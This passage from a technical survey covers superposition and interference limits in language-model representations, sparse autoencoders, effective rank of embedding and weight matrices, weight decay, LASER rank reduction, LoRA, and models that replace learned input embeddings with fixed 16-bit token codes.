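| One fixed linear map | k² log N are enough, and (k²/log k) log(N/k) are necessary |

With either a nonlinear search or a linear map, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports superposition. The number of features that can be active at once is much more limited. Doubling it roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for a nonlinear search and roughly quadruples the number needed for a linear map. Garg and colleagues also show that adding an offset and an activation function to the linear map does not substantially change the lower bound, so the ReLU trick from the one-dimensional example doesn't remove the limit in general.

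The upper bound comes from choosing directions so that every pair overlaps by less than ε/k, which means k active features together leak less than ε. Random directions meet this condition once there are enough dimensions. For 50,257 features and an error below one half, this takes roughly 700 dimensions when two features are active, 1,600 for three and 17,000 for ten. With that many dimensions, the error stays below one half for every possible combination of features. In most combinations, positive and negative leaks partly cancel, so typical errors are much smaller than this limit.

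Garg and colleagues prove the lower bound using the N by N matrix whose entry (i, j) measures how strongly the readout for feature i responds to feature j. A good readout makes this matrix close to the identity, with values near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. The matrix's rank cannot exceed d, but a 2003 theorem by Noga Alon shows that a matrix this close to the identity must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes noticeably. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that some feature has at least 2k interfering partners. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, and activating those k together pushes the error above ε.

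The direction that stores a feature can differ from the direction that reads it. Garg and colleagues construct examples in which all the stored vectors point in nearly the same direction and a linear map still recovers every feature. Recovering "cat" requires a reading direction that is nearly perpendicular to the stored vectors of all other features. A high cosine between two word vectors therefore doesn't prove that a model confuses the words. The lower bound on the number of dimensions still applies, because it holds for any choice of reading directions.

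### When interference helps

In most of these results, interference is noise that a model has to keep small or filter out. That is reasonable for independent features, but words are not independent. A text that contains "December" is more likely than others to contain "Christmas", so interference between the two may be useful evidence.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested this by giving the toy network real text, in a setup they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. They took passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and represented each as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that marks which of 10,000 frequent words it contains. The list leaves out common function words and ignores word order. The network compresses it and reconstructs each word as

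$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is the interference from all other words in the passage. If the words' occurrences followed only d independent patterns, the network could arrange its vectors so that the interference supplied exactly the part of the signal that the first term lacks. Real text follows more than d patterns, but a limited number of them account for much of its variation. The ReLU and the offset can then suppress much of the remaining error.

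A network that relies on correlations in this way also needs smaller weights. Filtering out interference requires each stored word to have a vector of length about one, so N words need a total squared weight of about N. Using the correlations means projecting the data onto d dimensions. In that case WᵀW is a projection matrix of rank d, and the total squared weight equals its trace:

$$\lVert W\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(W^\top W) = d$$

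For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total squared length of the word vectors would be 1,000 instead of 10,000. The average word would have a squared length of 0.1, and the other words in the passage would supply the remaining nine tenths of its signal. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours this solution because the total is smaller. A tight bottleneck also favours it, because the number of dimensions, d, is then much smaller than the number of words, N.

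In a small experiment with 12 artificial features, correlated in a circle, the network switched strategies as it was given more dimensions. With fewer than six, it placed the features in a circle that mirrored their correlations. With six to ten, it stored them as opposite pairs and used the ReLU to filter out the interference. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension.

On the Wikipedia text, a network with 200 dimensions grouped its word vectors into clusters such as sports terms, verbs and proper names. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. They suggest weight decay is one reason related features also cluster in real language models, most of which are trained with it.

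The names of the months show how the arrangement of vectors reflects which words appear together in text. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the vectors for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order when projected onto their two main directions. The vector for "Christmas" points the same way as those for the months it tends to occur with. If a passage contains both "December" and "Christmas", the interference from "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". If it contains all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel, and the network doesn't wrongly output "Christmas". A linear readout explains 98% of the variance in the months (R² = 0.98), even though no month's vector is perpendicular to all the others.

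"Beatles" is a more extreme example. When the network receives the word alone, it reconstructs almost nothing. In real passages, it reaches an R² above 0.5, and the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing the word. The network barely stores "Beatles" and reconstructs it mostly from related words, such as the band members' surnames.

This result is discouraging for the idea that a lower rank might reduce polysemy. Tightening the bottleneck moved words that occur together closer to each other, so a word's vector became more informative about the topic but less informative about the particular word. However, the experiment doesn't test senses directly, because it treats each word form as a single feature, with only one entry for "bank". Prieto and colleagues also note that the setup is much simpler than a language model, and that they have no complete theory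 of when each strategy prevails.

### Width and prediction loss

If interference limits what a model can represent, a wider model should make smaller errors. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that this partly explains the scaling law, in which a language model's loss falls as a power of its size.

The argument uses a version of the toy network. Suppose only feature j is active. Output i then receives an unwanted contribution of Wᵢ·Wⱼ, whose square adds to the error. When many vectors spread out evenly in d dimensions, their mean squared overlap is about 1/d, as in Welch's bound, so the loss should also fall as 1/d. In simulations it did, for quite different distributions of feature frequencies, as long as the network stored nearly all features. When the network stored only the most frequent features, the loss instead depended on how often the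 missing ones occurred. The 1/d rule also failed when the network stored nearly all features but their frequencies dropped off very steeply, though the frequencies of real tokens don't fall that fast.

Liu and colleagues switched between the two cases by varying weight decay, and a strong penalty made the network drop features. Prieto and colleagues found that the same penalty made their network rely on correlations between features. These findings are compatible because weight decay penalizes long vectors in both studies. A network can reduce that penalty by leaving out some features if they are independent, or by relying on other features to fill in for them when they are correlated.

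For real models, Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features and examined the output matrices of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between rows, scaled to length one, fell roughly as 1/d. They then fitted the loss as

$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\,\alpha}} + L_0$$

where L₀ is a part that doesn't depend on size, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from the published relation between loss and parameter count.

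The matching exponents are suggestive but don't establish the cause. Random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so the measurement on the output matrices shows only that the rows are spread out. Wider models are usually also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss must come from processing in the layers. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

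The formula also isn't a reliable guide to what happens at a very low rank, because it describes models in which every part gets wider together and its derivation assumes small overlaps. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), a more recent paper by two of the same researchers and a third, found that even the toy network stops following the 1/d rule when it gets too narrow. The experiment used 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with 50 active on average. Above a critical width, all features had vectors of similar length and the loss fell as 1/d. Below it, some features had vectors of normal length, the rest had vectors of almost zero length, and the loss depended only weakly on the width.

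The critical width grows roughly as E log(N/E), where E is the average number of active features. Apart from a constant factor, this matches the formula for nonlinear reading in the table above. When features differed in frequency, the rare ones lost their vectors first as the width shrank.

These results suggest that narrowing a representation reduces the number of features without making the remaining ones cleaner. Guo and colleagues found more stored features than dimensions at every width they examined, including widths far below the critical one. A narrower network lost many features entirely, and those it kept still overlapped.

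### Sparse autoencoders and the doubts about trained models

The features and their directions are unknown in a trained language model, unlike in a toy network, where the experimenter chooses the features and can look up the direction of each. The most widely used method for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, which does for hidden states roughly what Arora and colleagues' sparse coding did for word vectors.

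A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that receives a hidden state h and computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector a is much longer than h. Each entry of a, called a latent, stands for one candidate feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most latents at zero, either by penalising the total size of a or by keeping only its largest entries. Researchers then read the passages that activate a latent most strongly and try to name what the passages have in common.

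*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the method's well-known problems. Some latents never activate, others duplicate each other, one feature can split into several latents, and retraining from a different random start can produce different features. A good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the model uses those directions, since different sets of directions can rebuild the same vectors.

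Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia models with ones on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe what activates each latent, then measured how well the descriptions predicted where the latents were active. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, especially at larger sizes. The random copies' latents tended to respond to single tokens, whereas the trained models' latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A clear latent for the word "bank" could therefore appear in a model that has learned nothing about banks.

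Heap and colleagues also examined fixed word vectors, the case closest to embedding matrices. They trained sparse autoencoders on GloVe vectors and on random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and variance, and compared how much of the variation each could explain with a given number of active latents. The autoencoders did clearly better on artificial data made of sparse sums than on random vectors, but the gap between GloVe and random vectors was smaller. This weakens the case that ordinary word vectors are sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, although the test used a single random seed and didn't check whether the directions were meaningful. The stable directions that Arora and colleagues found with sparse coding are evidence for that view. Heap and colleagues conclude only that the usual scores can't show that sparse autoencoders find learned features, not that the autoencoders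 fail to find them.

The observation that superposition was meant to explain is also in doubt. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models. Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B and Shone and Dunlap's measurements, both from late 2026, suggest that most neurons there are much less mixed. If they are right, superposition has less mixing in neurons to explain.

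Neurons that respond to several features are weak evidence for superposition, because they can also occur without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that lie on perpendicular axes, with one neuron for each. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. Mixed neurons can also form in networks with more than enough neurons for every feature, because the random starting weights happen to assign several features to the same neuron and training doesn't separate them.

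Clean neurons are weak evidence about embedding rows. An activation function acts on each MLP neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Nothing similar applies to the coordinates of a word vector. In principle, one could multiply every row of an embedding matrix by the same invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that take the rows as input, and get a model that behaves identically. The new embedding matrix would have different coordinates but the same rank.

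## What rank trained embedding and weight matrices have

Trained matrices almost always have full rank, because they start as random numbers, which almost certainly gives them full rank, and training rarely shrinks a singular value to exactly zero. Exact rank therefore can't distinguish a matrix whose singular values are all similar in size from one with a few large singular values and the rest close to zero.

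### Measuring rank by degree

Effective rank, which Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli proposed in 2007, does make this distinction. Dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$R(W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The earlier matrix for "river", "money" and "bank" has singular values 3 and 1, so their shares of the total are 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy of these shares is 0.56, which gives an effective rank of about 1.75. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) explains that the effective rank is about 1 when one singular value dominates and equals the exact rank when all the non-zero singular values are equal.

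Researchers also use two other measures, which can give very different results. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Pseudo-rank is the number of singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of the sum of all the singular values. The table applies all the measures to the three-token matrix and to an invented matrix with one singular value of 100 and 99 singular values of 10.

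| Measure | Singular values 3 and 1 | One of 100, 99 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 2 | 100 |
| Effective rank | 1.75 | 88 |
| Stable rank | 1.11 | 1.99 |
| Pseudo-rank | 2 | 95 |

The second matrix has 99 equally weighted directions besides the dominant one, yet its stable rank is only about 2. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) uses effective rank for this reason.

A high effective rank isn't evidence of learned structure, because a random matrix can have one too. The singular values of a large random matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. For a random matrix the size of GPT-2's embedding table, they would all lie within about 12% of a common value, and the effective rank would be close to the maximum of 768. The effects of training appear as departures from this nearly flat spectrum.

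### The spectrum of an embedding table

*How Does Attention Help?* (2026) measures the singular values of GPT-2's embedding table after subtracting the average row. About 10 to 30 are clearly larger than the rest, which quickly flatten into a broad bulk. The paper treats the outliers as signal and the bulk as noise, because the bulk closely follows a curve from random matrix theory. But the curve is calculated using the same table's covariance, and any table with 65 rows per column would fit such a curve fairly well.

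Superposition would also produce a flat bulk. Rows overlap least on average when all the singular values are equal, by the argument behind Welch's bound, so a table with rows as distinct as possible would have a flat spectrum, like a table of random numbers. The spectrum alone can't show whether the bulk is noise or information that distinguishes thousands of tokens.

The spectrum looks different if tokens count as often as they occur in text. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, derive its shape from Zipf's law, by which the k-th most common token has a probability p_k proportional to k^−α, with α a little above 1. If the token vectors v_k have length one and are nearly perpendicular, then the matrix

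$$\Sigma = \sum_k p_k\, v_k v_k^\top$$

has eigenvalues close to the probabilities themselves. The singular values of the token vectors in a long text are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues, so they fall as k^−α/2. With α near 1, the hundredth is about a tenth of the first.

This power law describes running text, in which "the" contributes the same vector thousands of times. The V by d table has only one row per token, so the same embeddings can have a steep spectrum in text and a flat one in the table. The approximation also can't hold for the whole vocabulary, because there are far more tokens than embedding dimensions.

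Huang and colleagues studied the effect of storing a model's numbers with only 4 bits. They prove that the rounding error is proportionally largest for small singular values and that it raises the stable rank. In one measurement on the feed-forward layers of a GPT-2-sized model, the stable rank rose from 2.52 to 2.71. Random error can therefore raise a matrix's measured rank while destroying information.

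Directions with a recognisable meaning overlap in embedding tables, and much of this overlap reflects how people use words. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) defined 28 directions in the tables of Google's Gemma 3 models, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. Each direction was the average difference between the vectors in ten pairs of antonyms. The positions of 301 words along these directions had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with people's ratings of those words. Many pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The overlap between two directions tended to be greater when people's ratings on the two scales were more strongly correlated, and the correlation between these two measures was 0.76.

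The overlap affected the models' answers. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved the vector for a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to associate the word with "kind". Such side effects were larger when the cosine between the two directions was higher.

Three principal components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation in the words' positions on the 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. This figure covers only 28 hand-picked scales, so it does not show that the embedding matrix has a rank of about three. Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Whitening gives the centred embedding matrix the highest possible effective rank, but it reduced the correlations with human ratings by about 20%.

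### Effective rank and loss in output matrices

A model's output matrix is more directly connected to its loss, because it produces the scores for the next token. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) studied this connection in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 OLMo-style models with varied training settings and measured effective rank as a percentage of its maximum. The models had 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters and trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens.

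Models with a higher effective rank generally had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40% to 80%. Among 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5, it ranged from 10% to 80%. The worst models did not have the lowest effective rank. Effective rank also did not reliably predict how well a model would learn from fine-tuning.

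Training settings explain much of this variation. Small batches, which use less text per update, lowered the effective rank, though only marginally in the larger models. The loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes. Stronger weight decay raised the effective rank, but the smallest models had their lowest loss with weak decay. Models trained on more text had a higher effective rank and a lower loss. However, these models all trained for the same number of updates, so more text also meant larger batches. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that a high effective rank is a by-product of good settings rather than the cause of good performance.

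The effective rank of an output matrix can also change without affecting the loss, because the softmax cancels any vector added to every row. Suppose a random output matrix of GPT-2's shape has an effective rank of nearly 768. Adding a shared vector ten times as long as a typical row lowers the effective rank to about 235 but leaves the predictions exactly the same.

A matrix with a low effective rank may still depend on its small singular values. Some of the 4-million-parameter models had a good loss despite an extremely low effective rank, but the loss got much worse when Kulkarni and colleagues rounded their weights to fewer bits. Rounding does the most proportional damage to small singular values, so these models probably had useful information there. A low-rank constraint would remove those values, so it could harm a matrix even if its effective rank is already low.

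### Rank collapse and saturation

In an earlier paper, *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) attributed a failure of small models to low rank. They studied the Pythia models, which were trained on 300 billion tokens and have many saved checkpoints. In models of up to 410 million parameters, the loss began to rise late in training, an effect called saturation. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Pythia-160M scored 40.3% at its best checkpoint and 38% at its final one.

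The output matrices of the smaller models changed at roughly the same time. Their singular values had been growing more equal, but then abruptly became very unequal, with one far larger than the rest. Godey and colleagues attributed saturation to the softmax bottleneck, the limit that a narrow hidden state places on the probability distributions a model can output.

A narrow hidden state does not seem to be enough to cause saturation. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo-style model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The only architectural difference was that their model ran the attention and feed-forward steps of each layer one after the other, while Pythia runs them in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rose as its effective rank dropped sharply, but the new model showed neither change. A second version, trained with small batches on 8 billion tokens, gradually fell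 to a much lower effective rank, but its loss did not rise.

So a low effective rank doesn't by itself cause saturation. Kulkarni and colleagues say it isn't necessary for saturation either, but they report no model that saturated while keeping a high rank. The low-rank version was also trained on far less text than Pythia, and might have saturated with more training. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that Pythia's parallel layers contributed to the problem, but they don't determine the cause.

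The most common explanation for uneven spectra starts from word frequency. When the hidden state is h and the correct next token is y, a step of plain gradient descent changes row i of the output matrix in proportion to

$$\Delta w_i \;\propto\; (\delta_{iy} - p_i)\,h$$

where δ_iy is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The correct token's row moves towards h, and every other row moves away from it. A rare token is hardly ever the correct one, so its row mostly moves away from the hidden states that the model produces. If those hidden states have an average direction in common, thousands of rare tokens drift the opposite way together, and one direction of the matrix gains weight.

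Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that small batches strengthen this effect because frequent tokens dominate the updates. Other researchers whose work they review attribute the effect to how the AdamW optimizer scales its updates, or to features of the transformer architecture.

### Why weight decay lowers the rank of attention products

In attention layers, weight decay has the opposite effect on rank. An attention head compares two positions using the product of its query and key matrices. The rank of this product can't exceed the rank of either matrix, which is at most 64 in Pythia-70m. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, showed why weight decay can lower the product's rank further.

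Weight decay acts much like a penalty on the squared entries of both factors. With single numbers a and b whose product has to be s, the penalty ½(a² + b²) is smallest when both equal √s, and it is then s itself. A squared penalty on the factors has become a linear penalty on their product. The same holds for matrices:

$$\tfrac12\big(\lVert A\rVert_F^2 + \lVert B\rVert_F^2\big) \;\ge\; \sum_k \sigma_k(AB^\top)$$

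The two sides are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of training, the gap between them shrinks exponentially. A squared penalty pushes a singular value toward zero less strongly as the value shrinks, but a linear penalty pushes with the same force until the value reaches zero.

They work out the result for a simple linear network. Suppose the best matrix without a penalty has singular values 3 and 1, and the penalty has strength 1. With the penalty, a product of two learned matrices has singular values 2 and 0, so its rank is one. A single learned matrix has singular values 1.5 and 0.5, so its effective rank stays at 1.75. The theory therefore doesn't predict a lower rank for an embedding or output matrix, because a model learns each one as a single table, not as a product.

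The size of the effect depends on the model. Kobayashi and colleagues trained models with 125 million parameters and found that the usual weight decay of 0.1 noticeably lowered the rank of the attention products. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, changed little. With the feed-forward weight decay fixed at 0.1, it was 11.72 without weight decay in the attention layers, 11.67 with a weight decay of 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25.

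In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. With weight decay of 0.1, the attention products had nearly the full rank that the head size allows. With weight decay of 1.0, the pseudo-rank of the query–key product fell by about half, while the value–output product stayed close to full rank. Models trained with stronger weight decay also did better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues conjecture that lower rank contributes to this improvement, but weight decay also changed other properties of the models.

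Penalizing a matrix's singular values directly can reduce its rank with a smaller increase in loss. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, such a penalty cut the mean effective rank of a 257-million-parameter model by a factor of 2.17 and raised validation loss by 1.1%. The mean excludes the embedding and output matrices, so the result shows only that the matrices between them can work with far fewer strong directions.

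### What small singular values contain

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the singular values of the attention and feed-forward matrices in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the range expected for random matrices under the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Query matrices had many singular values above this range, while those of the attention output matrices mostly fell within it. Several feed-forward matrices had singular values both above and below the range. The input directions for the unusually small values aligned with the directions in which the layer's real inputs vary, which suggests that training had shaped them.

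For an input x, the k-th piece of a matrix contributes

$$\sigma_k\, u_k\, (v_k^\top x)$$

to the output. A piece with a small σ_k can still contribute a lot if the inputs are large along v_k. Eckart and Young's theorem doesn't take the inputs into account, so dropping the smallest singular values changes the matrix as little as possible but may change the output considerably.

Staats and colleagues tested this by sorting each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups and deleting one group at a time. In Pythia, deleting the largest tenth did the most damage, but in the feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting groups from the middle of the range. In BERT, deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions hardly affected final accuracy, but deleting it after fine-tuning lowered accuracy sharply.

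### LASER, or better answers from a lower rank

Removing small singular values can also improve a model's answers. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), which replaces a chosen weight matrix with its best low-rank approximation and involves no further training. For each model and task, they searched for the best matrix and rank on a fifth of the data and measured accuracy on the rest. These are some of their results, in per cent:

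| Task | GPT-J, before → after | Llama 2 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (CounterFact) | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| Multi-step questions (HotPotQA) | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| Gender from a short biography | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |

Most of the gains came from reducing the rank of feed-forward matrices in later layers, while doing the same in early layers did harm. On CounterFact, GPT-J improved most on facts that were rare in its training data. Before the intervention, it had often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the components that LASER removes, the model produced either such common words or a wrong answer of the right type. They suggest that the full matrix holds conflicting answers and that removing these components resolves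 the conflict.

LASER is probably the closest published result to what the rank-one proposal is meant to achieve, since lowering the rank sometimes left one clear answer where several had competed. But it reduces the rank of late feed-forward matrices and leaves the embedding matrix unchanged. The choice of matrix and rank also depends on the task. General prediction got slightly worse, with GPT-J's perplexity on its training data rising from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, depending on which feed-forward matrix Sharma and colleagues reduced.

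Later work also suggests that the removed components store which words tend to follow which, more than competing word meanings. According to *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024), feed-forward layers store these associations, such as "the" often following "in". Truncating these layers weakens the associations and lets the model use the answer given in the context.

*Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that reducing the rank of every layer uniformly can degrade performance unnecessarily, so a follow-up method, Tensor LASER, chooses a separate rank for each layer. Staats and colleagues point out that Sharma's group did no fine-tuning. This may explain why other researchers, who fine-tuned their models before reducing the rank, found small singular values essential. Staats's group warns that removing these values after alignment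 training could undo some of that training.

### Low-rank updates to full-rank weights

The success of low-rank fine-tuning can give the impression that the weights themselves have a low rank. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most familiar version, one freezes a trained matrix W and learns only an update to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the update has rank at most r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. But adding a matrix of rank r can lower the rank of W by at most r, so if W has full rank, W′ has rank at least 4,088.

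The rank of the update limits how many directions can change for the new task, not how many the model uses. A few directions can be enough because the update relies on W, which already contains what the model learned in pretraining.

Low-rank hidden states don't imply low-rank weights either. Staats and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Hao Yu and Jianxin Wu, who found that transformers' features often have a low rank although their weight matrices do not. This can happen because a full-rank matrix produces outputs that span only a few directions if its inputs span only a few. In Kulkarni and colleagues' small models, by contrast, the final hidden states had a substantially higher effective rank than the output matrix applied to them.

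## Limiting the rank of the input embedding

A model can have a low-rank input table from the start, so that its other weights adapt to the limit during training. The usual method writes the table as a product of two smaller matrices:

$$E = AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{V\times r}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times d}$$

Row i of A is a short vector of r numbers for token i. The matrix B, shared by all tokens, expands this vector to the model's full width d. Every row of E is then a weighted sum of the r rows of B, so the rank of E is at most r. The number of parameters falls from Vd to Vr + rd.

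### Learned tables of low rank

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) used this factorisation in *ALBERT*, a smaller variant of BERT, which learns by filling in masked words. With V = 30,000, d = 768 and r = 128, the table shrinks from 23.0 million parameters to 3.9 million. They argued that the input row represents a token without its context, whereas the hidden states represent it in context and so need more dimensions.

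They compared four values of r in two kinds of model, one with separate weights for each layer and one that reuses the same weights in every layer. These are the average scores over five language-understanding tasks:

| r | Separate layers | Shared layers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 81.3 | 79.0 |
| 128 | 81.7 | 80.1 |
| 256 | 81.8 | 79.6 |
| 768 (no factorisation) | 82.3 | 79.8 |

Lowering the maximum rank from 768 to 64 reduced scores by at most one point. But the tasks involve choosing an answer or marking a passage, so they don't measure how well the model predicts words.

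In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) ran a similar comparison on models that predict the next token. They trained models of width 384 on 10 million words, with three random seeds for each r. The average score on three tests was 44.1 at r = 64, 45.1 at r = 192 and 44.9 without factorisation. The model with r = 64 did best on grammar but worst at predicting the last word of a passage, scoring 9.8% against 12.9% without factorisation. This lower score may be due to the output matrix, which they factorised in the same way. They also think the bottleneck guards against overfitting, which matters more with so little text than in ordinary pretraining.

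Measurements of trained embedding tables can also suggest that a low rank would be enough. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki, 2025) estimates how many dimensions the input rows of Pythia models occupy locally, using the distances from each row to its five nearest neighbours. The estimates range from about 25 to 122, for models with widths of 128 to 5,120.

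A low intrinsic dimension, however, does not imply a low rank. The points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of one but span a plane, and a more winding curve can span hundreds of dimensions. The method also gave an estimate of only 130 for random vectors in 300 dimensions, so it underestimates high values. Kataiwa and colleagues found that low-rank updates to the embedding table of Pythia-410M performed clearly worse below a rank of about 25, close to the model's estimated intrinsic dimension. But they added these updates to a full-rank table, which kept its previously learned values.

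### A fixed 16-bit code for each token

Bochkov (2026), in *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, went much further in May 2026 and removed the learned table altogether. The vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, which is 2¹⁶, so 16 binary digits are just enough to give each token a different code. The code c(t) is simply the token's ID number written in binary. Repeating it 64 times gives a vector of the model's width, 1,024:

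$$x(t) = R\,c(t), \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} I_{16}\\ \vdots\\ I_{16}\end{pmatrix} \in \mathbb{R}^{1024\times 16}$$

Every input vector is a sum of some of the 16 columns of R, so the input vectors span at most 16 dimensions. Here they span exactly 16, because the vocabulary includes all the codes with a single 1. Training never changes these vectors, so the model loses 67.1 million trainable parameters, about 12.5% of the original 537.2 million.

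The rest of the model stayed the same, with 32 layers and a separate, fully trainable output matrix. Bochkov trained each version with three random seeds on a mixture of educational web pages and synthetic textbooks. A third version scrambled the codes with a fixed, reversible rule, so every token still had its own code but shared digits with different tokens than before.

| Input | Tokens per run | Mean held-out perplexity | Range across seeds |
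|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 17.1 billion | 2.44 | 4.8% |
| Binary codes | 17.1 billion | 2.36 | 4.6% |
| Scrambled codes | 16.3 billion | 2.39 | 4.5% |

The 3.3% difference between the learned table and the plain codes is smaller than the variation between seeds. Bochkov ran no statistical test of equivalence and claims neither that the codes are better nor that they are equally good. (Perplexity per token depends on the tokenizer, so these figures aren't comparable with those of other models.)

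These models were also weak. All versions scored about as well as random guessing on three of the benchmarks (WinoGrande, CommonsenseQA and MMLU), so their similar scores there are little evidence about the effect of the input embedding. Bochkov's models predicted the last word of a passage correctly 21% to 22% of the time, compared with 43% for SmolLM2-135M, a smaller model trained on over a hundred times as much text.

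The drop in accuracy was clearer in a larger experiment. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, published in October, Bochkov (2026) trained models with about 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The vocabulary had 49,152 tokens, which still required 16-bit codes, and the width was 2,048. The table gives percentage accuracy for both experiments, with ranges where there were several fixed-code versions.

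| Benchmark (score from guessing) | 0.5B, learned | 0.5B, fixed codes | 1.7B, learned | 1.7B, fixed codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 22.4 | 21.2–22.0 | 47.7 | 42.3–44.5 |
| Plausible continuation (HellaSwag, 25) | 31.3 | 31.8–32.3 | 57.8 | 51.4–53.3 |
| School science (ARC-Easy, 25) | 40.7 | 40.9–41.2 | 66.0 | 60.7–64.4 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA, 50) | 62.4 | 62.6–62.7 | 72.7 | 70.5–71.5 |

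The learned table scores higher on all four benchmarks in the larger models. Each version was trained only once, so we don't know how much these gaps would vary between runs, but they suggest that the near-tie in May happened partly because the models used then were too weak to show a difference.

The low rank may not be the main reason for the lower accuracy. A repeated code with eight 1s is a vector of length 32, while the learned rows start with a length of about 0.9. Rescaling all the codes to the shorter length left the rank at 16 but raised LAMBADA accuracy from 42.8% to 44.5%, which closed over a third of the gap. Adding a 25th layer, which restored about two thirds of the missing parameters, barely changed LAMBADA accuracy.

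Fixed codes have a lower rank than a learned table and are also frozen. A learned table with only 16 columns would help separate the two effects, but neither study includes one. The closest comparison is in an earlier paper, *Growing Transformers* (Bochkov, 2025), which compares nine-layer models trained with two kinds of frozen input, the 16-bit codes and full-width vectors computed from pictures of each token's characters. Training perplexity was 3.72 with the codes, 3.71 with the picture-based vectors and 3.77 with a learned table. These were single runs of small models, but they show no sign that the lower rank did harm.

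### How the layers can use an arbitrary code

Sixteen dimensions can distinguish 65,536 tokens if each token has its own 16-bit binary code. Many of these vectors overlap heavily. For example, two codes that differ in one bit, with seven and eight 1s, have a cosine of 0.94. But interference mainly causes errors when several features are active at once, and each input position contains exactly one token, so the next step only has to identify which code it received.

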